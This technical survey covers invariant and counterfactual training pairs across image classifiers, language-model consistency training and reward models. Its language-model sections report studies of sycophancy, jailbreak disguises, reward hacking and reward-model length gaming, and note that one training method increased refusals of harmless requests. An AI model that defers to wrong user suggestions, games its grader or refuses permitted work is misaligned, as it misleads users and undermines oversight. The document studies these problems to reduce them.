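No generator can separate two features that are perfectly correlated in its training data. When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had effusion, the classifier's AUC was 0.503 without synthetic images and 0.527 with causal edits. The generator learned from the same data, so it could not distinguish the signs of effusion from the signs of sex.

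### Changes that nobody asked for

A generator that learns from biased data can carry the bias into its edits. In the same study, patients with effusion were older on average. When a generator that followed associations changed a patient's effusion status, the patient's apparent age changed by an average of 9.7 years, compared with 3.8 years for the generator that followed the causal graph. If edits from the first generator were used as invariant pairs for another diagnosis, they would discourage a model from using either effusion or age.

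The causal graph prevented only some of these changes. Changing lung volume should not have affected effusion, since the graph treats lung volume as an effect of effusion, but about 31% of the causal edits also flipped the apparent effusion status. The graph must also be correct. When Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately reversed its arrows in an experiment with coloured digits, the causal generator did as badly as the worse of the two alternatives on every measure.

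### Screening edits with a teacher

If edits are unreliable, someone can check them before training. Counterfactual knowledge distillation does this for a classifier that already exists. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, apply it to a classifier for blond hair whose training data link hair colour to sex. The procedure has four steps:

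1. A generator edits each picture so as to change the classifier's prediction.
2. Automatic checks discard edits that failed to change the prediction or that no longer look like plausible pictures.
3. A teacher looks at what changed. If the hair colour changed, the classifier was right to change its prediction, and the teacher discards the edit. If only the sex changed, the teacher keeps the edit and gives it the original label.
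4. The classifier trains further on the original data and the edits that the teacher kept.

The kept edits are invariant pairs that the current classifier gets wrong, so the procedure spends no effort on spurious features the classifier already ignores. The teacher also only has to recognise a shortcut when shown one, rather than list the possible shortcuts in advance.

Checking every edit is laborious, so Bender and colleagues make each edit by moving the picture's features along one direction from a fixed list. The teacher then judges each direction once, instead of every edited picture. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edits for each combination, this reduces 5,000 decisions to 10.

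Judging directions instead of single edits works less well when a direction doesn't correspond cleanly to one concept. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) measures gain, the percentage of the gap between a classifier's average group accuracy and 100% that the correction closes. On an artificial dataset of grey squares, judging directions gave a gain of 80.1 and judging single edits gave 79.2. On the blond-hair task, judging directions gave only 20.9, compared with 32.7 for single edits, because a verdict on a direction admits or rejects all of its edits together. The teacher that judged single edits was a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it directly, so the figures for single edits are closer to an upper limit than to what a project should expect.

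The method can also reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Bender and colleagues found that a classifier for freight and passenger cars, tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures, relied on a view down a railway track and sometimes classified an empty track as a freight car. Correcting this raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. Many of the edits used for the correction recomposed the whole scene instead of just adding or removing rails, so the invariant pairs they produced were far from clean.

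### Editing text

Language models have made it easy to edit text, but knowing what to hold fixed is no easier than with images. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses causal knowledge to decide this. Its main application is predicting diagnoses from clinical notes, where a caregiver's writing style can become associated with the conditions that the caregiver usually treats. The diagnosis should not depend on who wrote the note, so the method generates a version of each note as another caregiver might have written it. To estimate how caregivers differ, it uses auxiliary data about the patients to match notes. Without matching, a comparison of two caregivers' notes would mix differences in style with differences between their patients.

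The typical error in rewriting is that the language model makes the requested change but also tidies the text. A rewritten note may have fewer spelling mistakes, fuller sentences and a different length, so it differs from the original in these ways as well as in style. If hurried notes full of mistakes are more common in emergencies, some of these differences may be real evidence about the patient.

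### Tests that a set of pairs can fail

Xing and colleagues use three tests that Monteiro and colleagues derived in 2023 from the axioms that counterfactuals in a structural causal model satisfy.

- Composition: asking the generator for no change should return the original image.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: the intended attribute should change, and the others should not.

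The first two tests need only a measure of how different two images look, but testing effectiveness requires running classifiers on the edited image. When the generator of Xing and colleagues changed the view, classifiers detected the intended view in 99.6% of cases and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. The last figure matters most for a pair that is supposed to keep an effusion diagnosis fixed. Some of the disagreement comes from classifier error, since the classifiers are much less accurate for effusion than for view or sex. But edits of the patient's age preserved effusion status in 82.7% of cases, which suggests that changing the view does disturb the evidence of effusion.

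An edit that changes almost nothing can pass some of these tests. One of the rival generators in the study had a perfect reversibility score for age edits and preserved view, sex and effusion in at least 95.8% of cases. But its edited images missed the requested age by 22.5 years on average, compared with 9.4 years for the new generator. Someone who looked only at what the edits preserved would have chosen the rival, whose pairs contain little information about what a model should ignore.

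Effectiveness scores also depend on the classifier used to measure them. Xing and colleagues tested the same edited images with six other effusion classifiers. Measured this way, the new generator changed effusion status in 32.0% to 47.2% of cases, compared with 65.9% using the original classifiers. The ranking of the generators was almost the same under all six, so such scores are better for choosing between generators than for deciding whether pairs are good enough to use.

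A stricter test is to make the edit and then measure again from the decoded image. Bender and colleagues count an edit as verified only if the real classifier changes its prediction on that image and encoding the image again shows that the intended feature moved. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, a calculation on the features alone indicated that one direction changed 309 predictions, but only 4 of these changes were verified. For a direction that added or removed a jet of water, the count fell from 444 to 92.

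Even a change that alters several classifiers' predictions may not be recognisable to a person. On the blond-hair task, one slow editing method changed predictions convincingly in 96.5% of cases, compared with 58.9% for the method of Bender and colleagues, but often by painting masks and textures onto faces. Correcting the classifier with the slow method's edits gave a gain of 23.4, compared with 35.5 for Bender and colleagues' method. People therefore need to look at a random sample of pairs, whatever the scores.

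### Rewriting twice

The reversibility test compares the original with a copy that the editor has rewritten twice. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, responds to an attribute such as sentiment. It compares the second rewrite with the first instead of with the original.

Suppose a note contains ten spelling mistakes, and each rewrite removes 90% of the mistakes in the text it starts from, whatever else it changes. The first rewrite changes the style and leaves one mistake. The second starts from the first, restores the original style and leaves 0.1 mistakes on average. The original and the first rewrite differ by nine mistakes, while the two rewrites differ by 0.9. Both pairs show the full change in style, but the second has a tenth of the unwanted difference. A detail that the first rewrite drops will usually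 be missing from the second too, so it won't add a difference between them.

Likewise, passing both images in a Waterbirds pair through the same software would remove most of the difference caused by their file formats.

Rewriting twice cannot remove an error that depends on the direction of the edit. If a language model always lengthens a text when making it polite and shortens it when making it blunt, the two rewrites will differ in length as much as the original and the first rewrite did. Both rewrites may also be unlike anything people write, so a model trained on them may learn little about real text even if they differ only in the intended property.

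### Errors that no test on the edits can find

Suppose every scan from two X-ray machines shows a small patch in one lung. For each machine, the patch is in the left lung in half of the scans and in the right lung in the other half, and nobody has recorded the side. One generator makes a scan look as if it came from the other machine and leaves the patch where it is. Another does the same but also moves the patch to the other lung.

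Both generators produce the correct mix of scans for each machine. Both return the original scan when asked for no change, or when asked to switch machines and then switch back. Their edited images look like they came from the other machine, and the patient's age and sex stay the same. The second generator passes all these tests, yet its pairs would teach a model to ignore which lung has the patch. If each patient in the training data was scanned on only one machine, the data cannot be used to tell which generator is right. Researchers describe this problem by saying that counterfactuals are not identifiable from ordinary data.

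Xing and colleagues accept a version of this limit, noting that nobody can test for unobserved confounding with images and labels alone. They describe their edits as counterfactuals relative to the model they fitted, not as what would have happened to the patient. They also found that the noise pattern, which should be independent of the recorded attributes, still contained a great deal of information about them. A simple classifier could recover the view from it with an AUC of 0.967.

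Real pairs can provide evidence that generated pairs cannot. If a hospital scanned a few volunteers on both machines, one volunteer with a visible patch would be enough to show whether the patch stays in the same lung. A small set of repeated measurements is therefore useful for checking the generator, even in a project that generates most of its pairs.

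## Pairs for training language models

A language model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then switch to a wrong option when the user writes "I believe the answer is B". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users "sycophancy". *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure of invariance. Each reply can look reasonable on its own, so the problem shows only when someone compares the replies to two versions of the same prompt.

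Consistency training uses such versions as invariant pairs. Each pair contains a plain question and the same question with a cue added, which is text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it. Training pushes the model to respond to both in the same way. A program can insert the cue and leave every other word alone, so these pairs have almost none of the pair noise that comes with editing photographs or rewriting notes. Deciding whether the model should ignore the cue is harder.

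### Matching answers and matching activations

In the bird examples, the model learned what to predict from the labelled pictures and what to ignore from the pairs. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, uses no labels. The model first answers the question without the cue, and fine-tuning then trains it to give the same reply when the prompt contains the cue.

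Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare BCT with their own activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state instead of its words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT minimises the average over tokens t and layers l of

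‖h_{t,l}(cued prompt) − h⁰_{t,l}(plain prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h⁰ for those of the original model. Keeping h⁰ fixed stops the model from closing the gap by changing how it processes the plain question. ACT compares only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts are identical. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, training became unstable.

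They also tested whether matching activations would help at all. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on cued questions and replaced its activations at every layer with those from the plain question. The model then resisted wrong suggestions 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Replacing the activations at a single layer gave 65%. ACT reached 64%, so it achieved about two fifths of the gain from replacing them at every layer.

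In the sycophancy experiments, the user always favoured a wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. BCT did not lower accuracy on plain questions, and on the two largest Gemma models it raised accuracy by about two standard errors. Fine-tuning on replies from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worse than BCT in almost every comparison, so it matters that the targets come from the model being trained.

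Irpan and colleagues also paired harmful requests with disguised versions of them. BCT made models much less likely to comply with the disguised versions, and ACT had a smaller effect. But BCT also made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Four methods on the same data

If every suggestion in a test is wrong, a model that ignores all suggestions scores as well as one that can tell good suggestions from bad. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) tested which of these behaviors consistency training produces. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. Attention consistency training (AttCT; *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026) matches how much attention the model gives each part of the question. Rate-matching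 consistency training (RMCT) samples many answers with and without the cue, then trains the model by reinforcement learning to choose the suggested option equally often in both cases.

All four methods used the same 1,213 training questions, each with a suggested answer placed before it. The suggestion was correct for 239 of them. Gupta and colleagues then measured two rates:

- Harmful-cue following starts from questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. It is the share on which a wrong suggestion makes the model give the suggested option.
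- Helpful-cue following starts from questions that the model answers wrongly without a cue. It is the share on which a correct suggestion makes the model answer correctly.

Ideally, training would lower the harmful rate and leave the helpful rate unchanged. The table shows how much less often Llama followed harmful cues after training, both for the kind of cue used in training and for five other kinds, such as worked examples with wrong labels.

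| Method | Fall for the trained cue | Average fall for five other cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 points | under 0.1 points |
| ACT | 31.8 points | 9.5 points |
| AttCT | 28.0 points | 7.3 points |
| RMCT | 51.3 points | 23.3 points |

On Gemma, BCT and RMCT reduced harmful-cue following for the trained cue by at least three quarters, and ACT and AttCT reduced it by about half. Some of RMCT's success is misleading, because the trained model answered D to 54% of plain questions. A model that favors D will seldom follow a suggestion of A, even if it hasn't learned to ignore suggestions. Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency objective with an ordinary one to rule out trivial solutions, such as always answering D, which is perfectly consistent.

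Not all of BCT's effect comes from the pairs. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the same targets without any cues. This control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue on Gemma, but increased cue following on Llama.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Gupta and colleagues would call a method selective if it reduced helpful-cue following by at most half as much as harmful-cue following. Instead, the methods reduced helpful-cue following more. The ratio of the helpful-cue drop to the harmful-cue drop was between 1.10 and 1.32 on Gemma, and between 1.24 and 1.36 for three of the methods on Llama. For BCT on Llama it was 3.55, because harmful-cue following hardly fell when averaged over cue positions.

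The two rates come from different questions, so the researchers also tried both kinds of suggestion on the same questions. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less. Depending on the method, the rate fell by anywhere from 2 points less to 7 points more for correct suggestions than for wrong ones.

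This second test is hard to pass, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a correct suggestion from a wrong one. The first comparison is easier, because a model could do well on it by keeping its answer when confident and deferring to the user when unsure. None of the methods taught the models to do this.

The result can be read as a problem of pair validity, although this is an interpretation and Gupta and colleagues do not put it that way. Suppose a question has K options, the user's suggestion h is right with probability r, and wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the other options. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives to option a on the plain question. After seeing the suggestion, the model should make its probability for a proportional to

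p(a) · L(h | a), where L(h | a) = r if a = h, and (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise.

If r = 1/K, the user is right no more often than chance. Both values of L are then equal, so the suggestion should not affect the answer, and the plain and cued prompts form a valid invariant pair. If the user does better than chance, the suggestion is evidence about the answer and the pair is invalid.

For example, suppose the model gives options A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the user suggests B. If users are right 25% of the time, A should stay at 60%. If they are right 80% of the time, B should rise to 75% and A should fall to about 19%. A model that satisfied the consistency objective perfectly would leave A at 60% in both cases.

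The suggestions in the training data were right 20% of the time, which is close to chance for questions with four options, so ignoring them was sensible on that data. Ignoring suggestions is less sensible for an assistant whose users are often experts. As with a bird's habitat, whether a model should ignore the evidence depends on how much the evidence's reliability varies across the settings where people will use the model.

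### Targets that take the suggestion into account

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. One variant, Bayes-BCT, samples each target from the distribution above, with an assumed value of r. Another, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct labels to keep the model's own answer if it is correct and to replace a wrong answer with the correct one if the suggestion was correct. It drops all other examples.

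On Gemma, helpful-cue following fell 1.26 times as much as harmful-cue following under ordinary BCT, 1.45 times as much under Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8, and 1.06 times as much under gold-gated BCT. All three ratios are far above the threshold of one half. Both variants preserved more helpful-cue following than ordinary BCT, but only because they reduced cue following less overall. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

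The make-up of the gold-gated data may partly explain this. Gemma answered 45% of the plain questions correctly. For the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, 144 of these answers disagreed with the suggestion. These counts imply that gold-gated BCT kept roughly 690 questions and that the suggestion was right in about 35% of them. That is above chance, so training on these data rewards some trust in suggestions. To be selective, the model would also have to learn to rely on suggestions mainly when it is unsure, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach this.

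Gupta and colleagues point to a different approach by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who used cues that were correct half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers instead of consistent ones. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

### Suggestions in new places

Every training cue came before the question. Gupta and colleagues tested suggestions there and in three other places: just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The methods mostly worked well when the suggestion came before the options and much less well when it came after them. At the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of harmful-cue following on both models, and BCT made it worse on Llama. RMCT on Llama was the exception, since the share it removed was only 36 percentage points lower at the end of the prompt than before the question, compared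 with at least 85 points lower for the other three methods.

ACT on Llama removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the suggestion came before the options and only 17% when it came after, even among suggestions that the original model had followed about equally often in both positions. This comparison tests whether suggestions near the end are simply harder to resist.

This looks like a failure of coverage, although that too is an interpretation. The training pairs showed how a suggestion at the front changes the model's activations, but not how one at the end does. Similarly, a model trained on UrbanCars pairs that vary only the background can still rely on the cow. The gap is especially clear for ACT and AttCT because in Gemma and Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. A suggestion at the front can therefore alter the activations for the whole question,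 which training teaches the model to undo, but a suggestion at the end leaves those activations unchanged, so training has nothing to correct there.

More varied pairs helped, as expected if coverage was the problem. When Gupta and colleagues trained BCT with suggestions in all four places, it worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt on both models, but its effect at the front was halved on Llama. Other training choices also matter. BCT normally trains the model to predict both the prompt and the reply. On Gemma, a version that trained only on the reply depended much less on position, even though all its training suggestions came at the front. That version also used no general instruction data and a learning rate ten times higher, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

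Earlier work had identified a small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry a cue's influence to the answer. After consistency training, resetting these heads to their values on the plain question corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining cue-caused errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the influence of cues but not removed the mechanism behind it, which may be why a suggestion in an unfamiliar place still affected the answer.

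### Learning from replies to the cued prompt

BCT's targets are fixed texts that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorise the surface form of such texts. In their method, published in May 2026, the model in training answers the cued prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain prompt and scores each token of that answer. The penalty for token y_t is

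log π(y_t | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − log π₀(y_t | plain prompt, earlier tokens),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the cue raises the probability of "B" to 80% when the frozen copy gives it 10%, the penalty for answering "B" is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. Because the model keeps producing new answers, it gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs and tested them on 6,000 others. Before this training, the models gave the user's suggested wrong answer in 15.4% of cases on average. BCT-style training lowered this to 11.2%, and the new method lowered it to 8.1%. Models sometimes choose the same wrong option without any suggestion, so the researchers subtracted that rate to isolate the suggestion's effect. This effect fell by 76–85% with the new method and by 36–72% with BCT-style training.

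The new method also did less damage to other abilities. One model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks after BCT-style training against sycophancy, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores with the new method. However, all the suggestions in this study were wrong. The penalty is lowest when a suggestion has no effect, so the method has no way to preserve the influence of correct suggestions.

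The same procedure can use pairs in which the extra text is helpful. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and gave the model being trained only a parent's request for a recipe. They wanted the model to mention the danger without a reminder. On prompts from unfamiliar areas of safety, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third.

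### When the reference answer is biased

The condition θ·δ = 0 treats the two members of a pair alike, whereas consistency training uses the response to the plain prompt as a reference for the response to the cued one. Suppose a model behaves badly on 10% of plain prompts and 40% of cued ones. Perfect consistency training would lower the rate on cued prompts to 10%. If the rates were reversed, the same training would raise the rate on cued prompts from 10% to 40%.

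Ordinary errors in the reference have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the 144 cases in which Gemma disagreed with a correct suggestion became training examples, and each taught the model to reject the right answer in favour of its own wrong one.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already sycophantic. They first fine-tuned open models on about 20 arithmetic examples in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The resulting models tended to confirm wrong answers too. ACT then raised the rate at which they agreed with wrong answers by 18.8 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

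Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to the reference answers. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answer plain prompts well, but the models Africa and Mani used often showed the unwanted behaviour even on plain prompts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the paper's example, the plain prompt is only a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with. Any bias in the reply would have to take another form, such as the stock phrases of validation and praise that Africa and Mani found in the sycophantic models' outputs.

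Across the consistency methods that Africa and Mani tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. In models fine-tuned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded, however, ACT reduced this exploitation by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces stable behaviour.

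Developers can reduce the risk by checking the plain answers before using them as targets. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model refused in their plain form. When the correct answers are known, a similar filter could remove wrong targets, but the results for gold-gated BCT show that correct targets alone do not make a model selective.

### Two kinds of pair for reward models

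Developers usually train a reward model to score the quality of answers, using people's choices between two answers. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, addresses this with edited answers. A language model first lists the attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes, which gives a pair with a known winner. Like label-flipping pairs, these pairs change something that should matter, so nobody has to list the spurious attributes. If the rewritten answer wins about as often as it loses, traces of the rewriting do not predict the winner.

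A rewrite that improves an answer's quality can also change other properties. For example, adding missing facts usually makes an answer longer. Suppose a reward model scores answers as w_q·q + w_l·l, where q is quality and l is length, and the improved answer is one unit higher in both. The loss for this pair is −log σ(w_q + w_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which depends only on the sum of the weights. Training that starts with both weights at zero therefore raises them equally, and the model learns to reward length.

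Crome corrects this with pairs that it labels as ties. It takes the same two answers and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so they no longer differ in relevant quality, but one is still longer. The difference is now (0, 1). If Δ is the difference in score, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest at Δ = 0. The tie therefore pushes w_l to zero, and the model can account for the original preference only through w_q. Crome also makes ties from the unedited answer pairs, which helps with spurious attributes that the rewrites never change.

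Unlike the linear model, a neural network could learn to score two irrelevant answers equally and still favour longer answers when both are relevant. One alternative that the paper tests keeps the original question and rewrites the worse answer until it is as good as the better one. Labelling these pairs as ties constrains the model on relevant answers, but the label is wrong whenever the two answers still differ in quality.

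Every kind of tie tested beat training without ties. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Quality-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which alters the same comparisons in ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing. These results fit the concern about irrelevant answers but do not establish it as the cause.

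The paper also proves that, in a simplified model, training on quality edits approximately recovers the true effect of each quality attribute. The proof assumes that these edits don't change any spurious attribute. Ties are meant to correct for such changes, so only the experiments support using them.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% when used to train a version of Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions, reached 82.5%. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations in reWordBench. The relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench was 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so much of Crome's advantage on altered text comes from being more accurate in general.

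Crome also did better at choosing among a language model's answers. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers to a prompt, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. With only 4 answers, the figures were 28.1% and 13.9%. A larger set of answers is more likely to include one with an unusual feature that a reward model scores too highly, so a more robust reward model's advantage should grow with the number of answers.

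### Scoring relevance without edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) describes CARP, which measures how well an answer reflects its prompt instead of editing the answers that people compared. A small network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. Its reconstruction error, s, is low when the answer contains a lot of information about what the user asked.

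The decoder's training data contain four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. These answers share the user's intention but differ in length and style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common. They resemble invariant pairs, except that the rest of their content is not held fixed. In a test against longer or more flattering rewrites, the decoder gave the original answer a lower error in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% with one answer per prompt, and 83.3% with one answer to each of 80,000 prompts. Several answers to the same prompt were more useful than the same number of answers to different prompts.

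CARP then adds the error to the usual loss for a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r:

−log σ((R_c − R_r) + k(s_c − s_r)),

where R is the reward model's score and k sets the strength of the adjustment. If the preferred answer reflects the prompt better, s_c − s_r is negative, and the model has to separate the two scores further to reach the same loss. Lu and colleagues show that, in theory, the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus k·s.

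CARP showed a weaker preference for length than an ordinary reward model. Lu and colleagues tested this by rewriting each answer twice, first to lengthen it and then to shorten it, and comparing the two rewrites. The ordinary model preferred the shorter version only 24.6% of the time, while CARP preferred it 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected with no length preference.

Both methods have results for Gemma-2-9B reward models that score each answer separately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

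| Category | Ordinary model in the Crome study | Crome | Ordinary model in the CARP study | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 95.7% | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| Average | 79.1% | 85.5% | 83.1% | 85.4% |

The final averages are almost equal, but the studies used different preference data and their ordinary models differ by four points, so we can't tell from the table which method is better. The safety results do reflect a difference in design. When a user asks for something harmful, a refusal reflects the request less closely than a compliant answer does, so CARP's error term favours the compliant answer. Lu and colleagues switch the term off in extreme cases, but CARP still did slightly worse on safety than their ordinary model. Crome's quality attributes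 can include safety, so the reward model learns to score an answer lower when an edit makes it less safe.

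## Causal and empirical methods compared

Most methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations don't use counterfactual pairs. Some use annotations of each training example's environment or group, and others try to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. Causal methods assume that some relationship between the features and the label stays the same in every environment, as a causal mechanism would, and look for a model that relies only on that relationship. Empirical methods give more weight to the kinds of examples that ordinary training neglects, without assuming anything about mechanisms.

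### Comparing environments

Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a model as a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

In ColoredMNIST, the best weight on colour is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 where it agrees 80% of the time. No single classifier is therefore best in both environments if the representation contains both shape and colour. A representation that contains only shape meets IRM's condition, because the best weight on shape is ln 3 in both environments.

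Checking every possible representation is impractical, so the usual version, IRMv1, adds a penalty instead. Let R_e be the loss in environment e when we multiply all the model's scores by a number s. IRMv1 minimises the sum over environments of

R_e + λ·(dR_e/ds)², at s = 1.

If the model is already the best one for an environment, rescaling its scores cannot lower the loss there, so the slope is zero. ERM on the pooled ColoredMNIST environments gives colour a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. Its slope is −0.058 in the 90% environment, where larger scores would lower the loss, and +0.058 in the 80% environment, where smaller scores would. The shape model has a slope of zero in both. Because ERM's slopes are small, λ has to exceed about 60 before the shape model has the lower total. Bai and colleagues try values of λ from 100 to 100,000.

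V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences in the loss itself. It minimises

average of R_e + β · variance of R_e,

with both taken across the training environments. The pooled ERM model has a loss of 0.29 in the 90% environment and 0.42 in the 80% environment, while the shape model has a loss of 0.56 in both. The shape model wins once β exceeds about 44.

Requiring equal losses is stricter than requiring a shared best classifier. In the earlier example of close and distant birds, a model that gave exactly the right probabilities still had different losses at the two sites. If both sites were training environments, V-REx would penalise this model and IRM would not.

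### How many environments, and how many pairs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves how many environments IRM needs when the input is a linear function of stable and spurious features. If there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, any useful linear representation that meets IRM's condition ignores the spurious features. With fewer environments, a representation that uses spurious features can meet the condition and have a lower loss than the best stable model, so IRM would select it.

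Suppose a car's background and the object beside the car are two numerical features, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the label y is +1 or −1.

| | Mean of background | Mean of object | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9y | 0.3y | 1.2y |
| Environment 2 | 0.3y | 0.9y | 1.2y |
| Deployment | −0.6y | −0.6y | −1.2y |

Each spurious feature's relationship with the label changes between training environments, but the relationship between their sum and the label does not. IRM can therefore keep the sum, even though its relationship with the label reverses in deployment. Requiring a combination of spurious features to have the same relationship with the label in every training environment gives one equation per environment, so with d spurious features and at most d environments, some combination usually satisfies them all.

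Two exact pairs would be enough here, one that changes only the background and one that changes only the object. In general, d exact pairs can replace d + 1 environments, as long as their differences together span all d spurious dimensions. The difference in effort is much larger than the difference in number, because each environment is a whole labelled dataset with its own correlations, while a pair is two images that need no label. In the image features that Bai and colleagues use for UrbanCars, it takes 151 directions to account for 90% of the total squared size of background changes. Nobody is likely to find over 150 suitable environments, but making a few hundred pairs is feasible.

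Robustness also depends on how the environments differ. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tests several methods on ColoredMNIST with extra environments. Accuracy still differed greatly between a typical environment and one where the correlation between colour and label was reversed when the extra environment had colour agreeing with the label 70% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the extra environment also reversed the correlation.

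*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that the theorem's result for IRMv1 relies on assuming binary labels and Gaussian noise, and that IRMv1 fails in more general linear problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear classifier can miss the invariant predictor even with unlimited data from infinitely many environments.

### Using group labels

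GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. In the two-feature bird model, with one group for each combination of label and background, GroupDRO produces the shape model, because any weight on the background would push the loss of at least one group above 0.50.

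The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst one. This guarantee covers a site where most waterbirds are on land, but not a site with a background that no group contains. It is also of little use for a large network that has memorised its training data. Once the network fits all 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, their training loss is close to zero and reweighting them changes almost nothing, so Sagawa and colleagues combined GroupDRO with strong regularisation. Groups also shrink quickly as the number of spurious features grows. UrbanCars has eight groups, and the smallest contain ten training images each.

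Last-layer retraining involves training a network in the ordinary way, freezing every layer except the last, and fitting a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. Only this small dataset needs group labels. The background agrees with the label half the time in it, so the background's weight in the bird model is ln 1 = 0. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that last-layer retraining can restore robustness, according to the literature review in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025).

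Last-layer retraining can use only the features that reach the final layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) tests whether earlier layers hold more useful features. Classifiers trained on earlier layers without any data from the deployment distribution often did about as well as last-layer retraining with such data.

LISA creates new training examples by averaging two existing ones that have either the same label but different environments, or different labels but the same environment. Averaging a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land blurs the background and keeps the label, much as an invariant pair does. Averaging a waterbird and a landbird that are both on land changes the label but keeps the type of background, much as a label-flipping pair does. LISA needs no editing, but because the two pictures show different birds, it doesn't isolate the background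 for any single bird.

### Inferring the groups from mistakes

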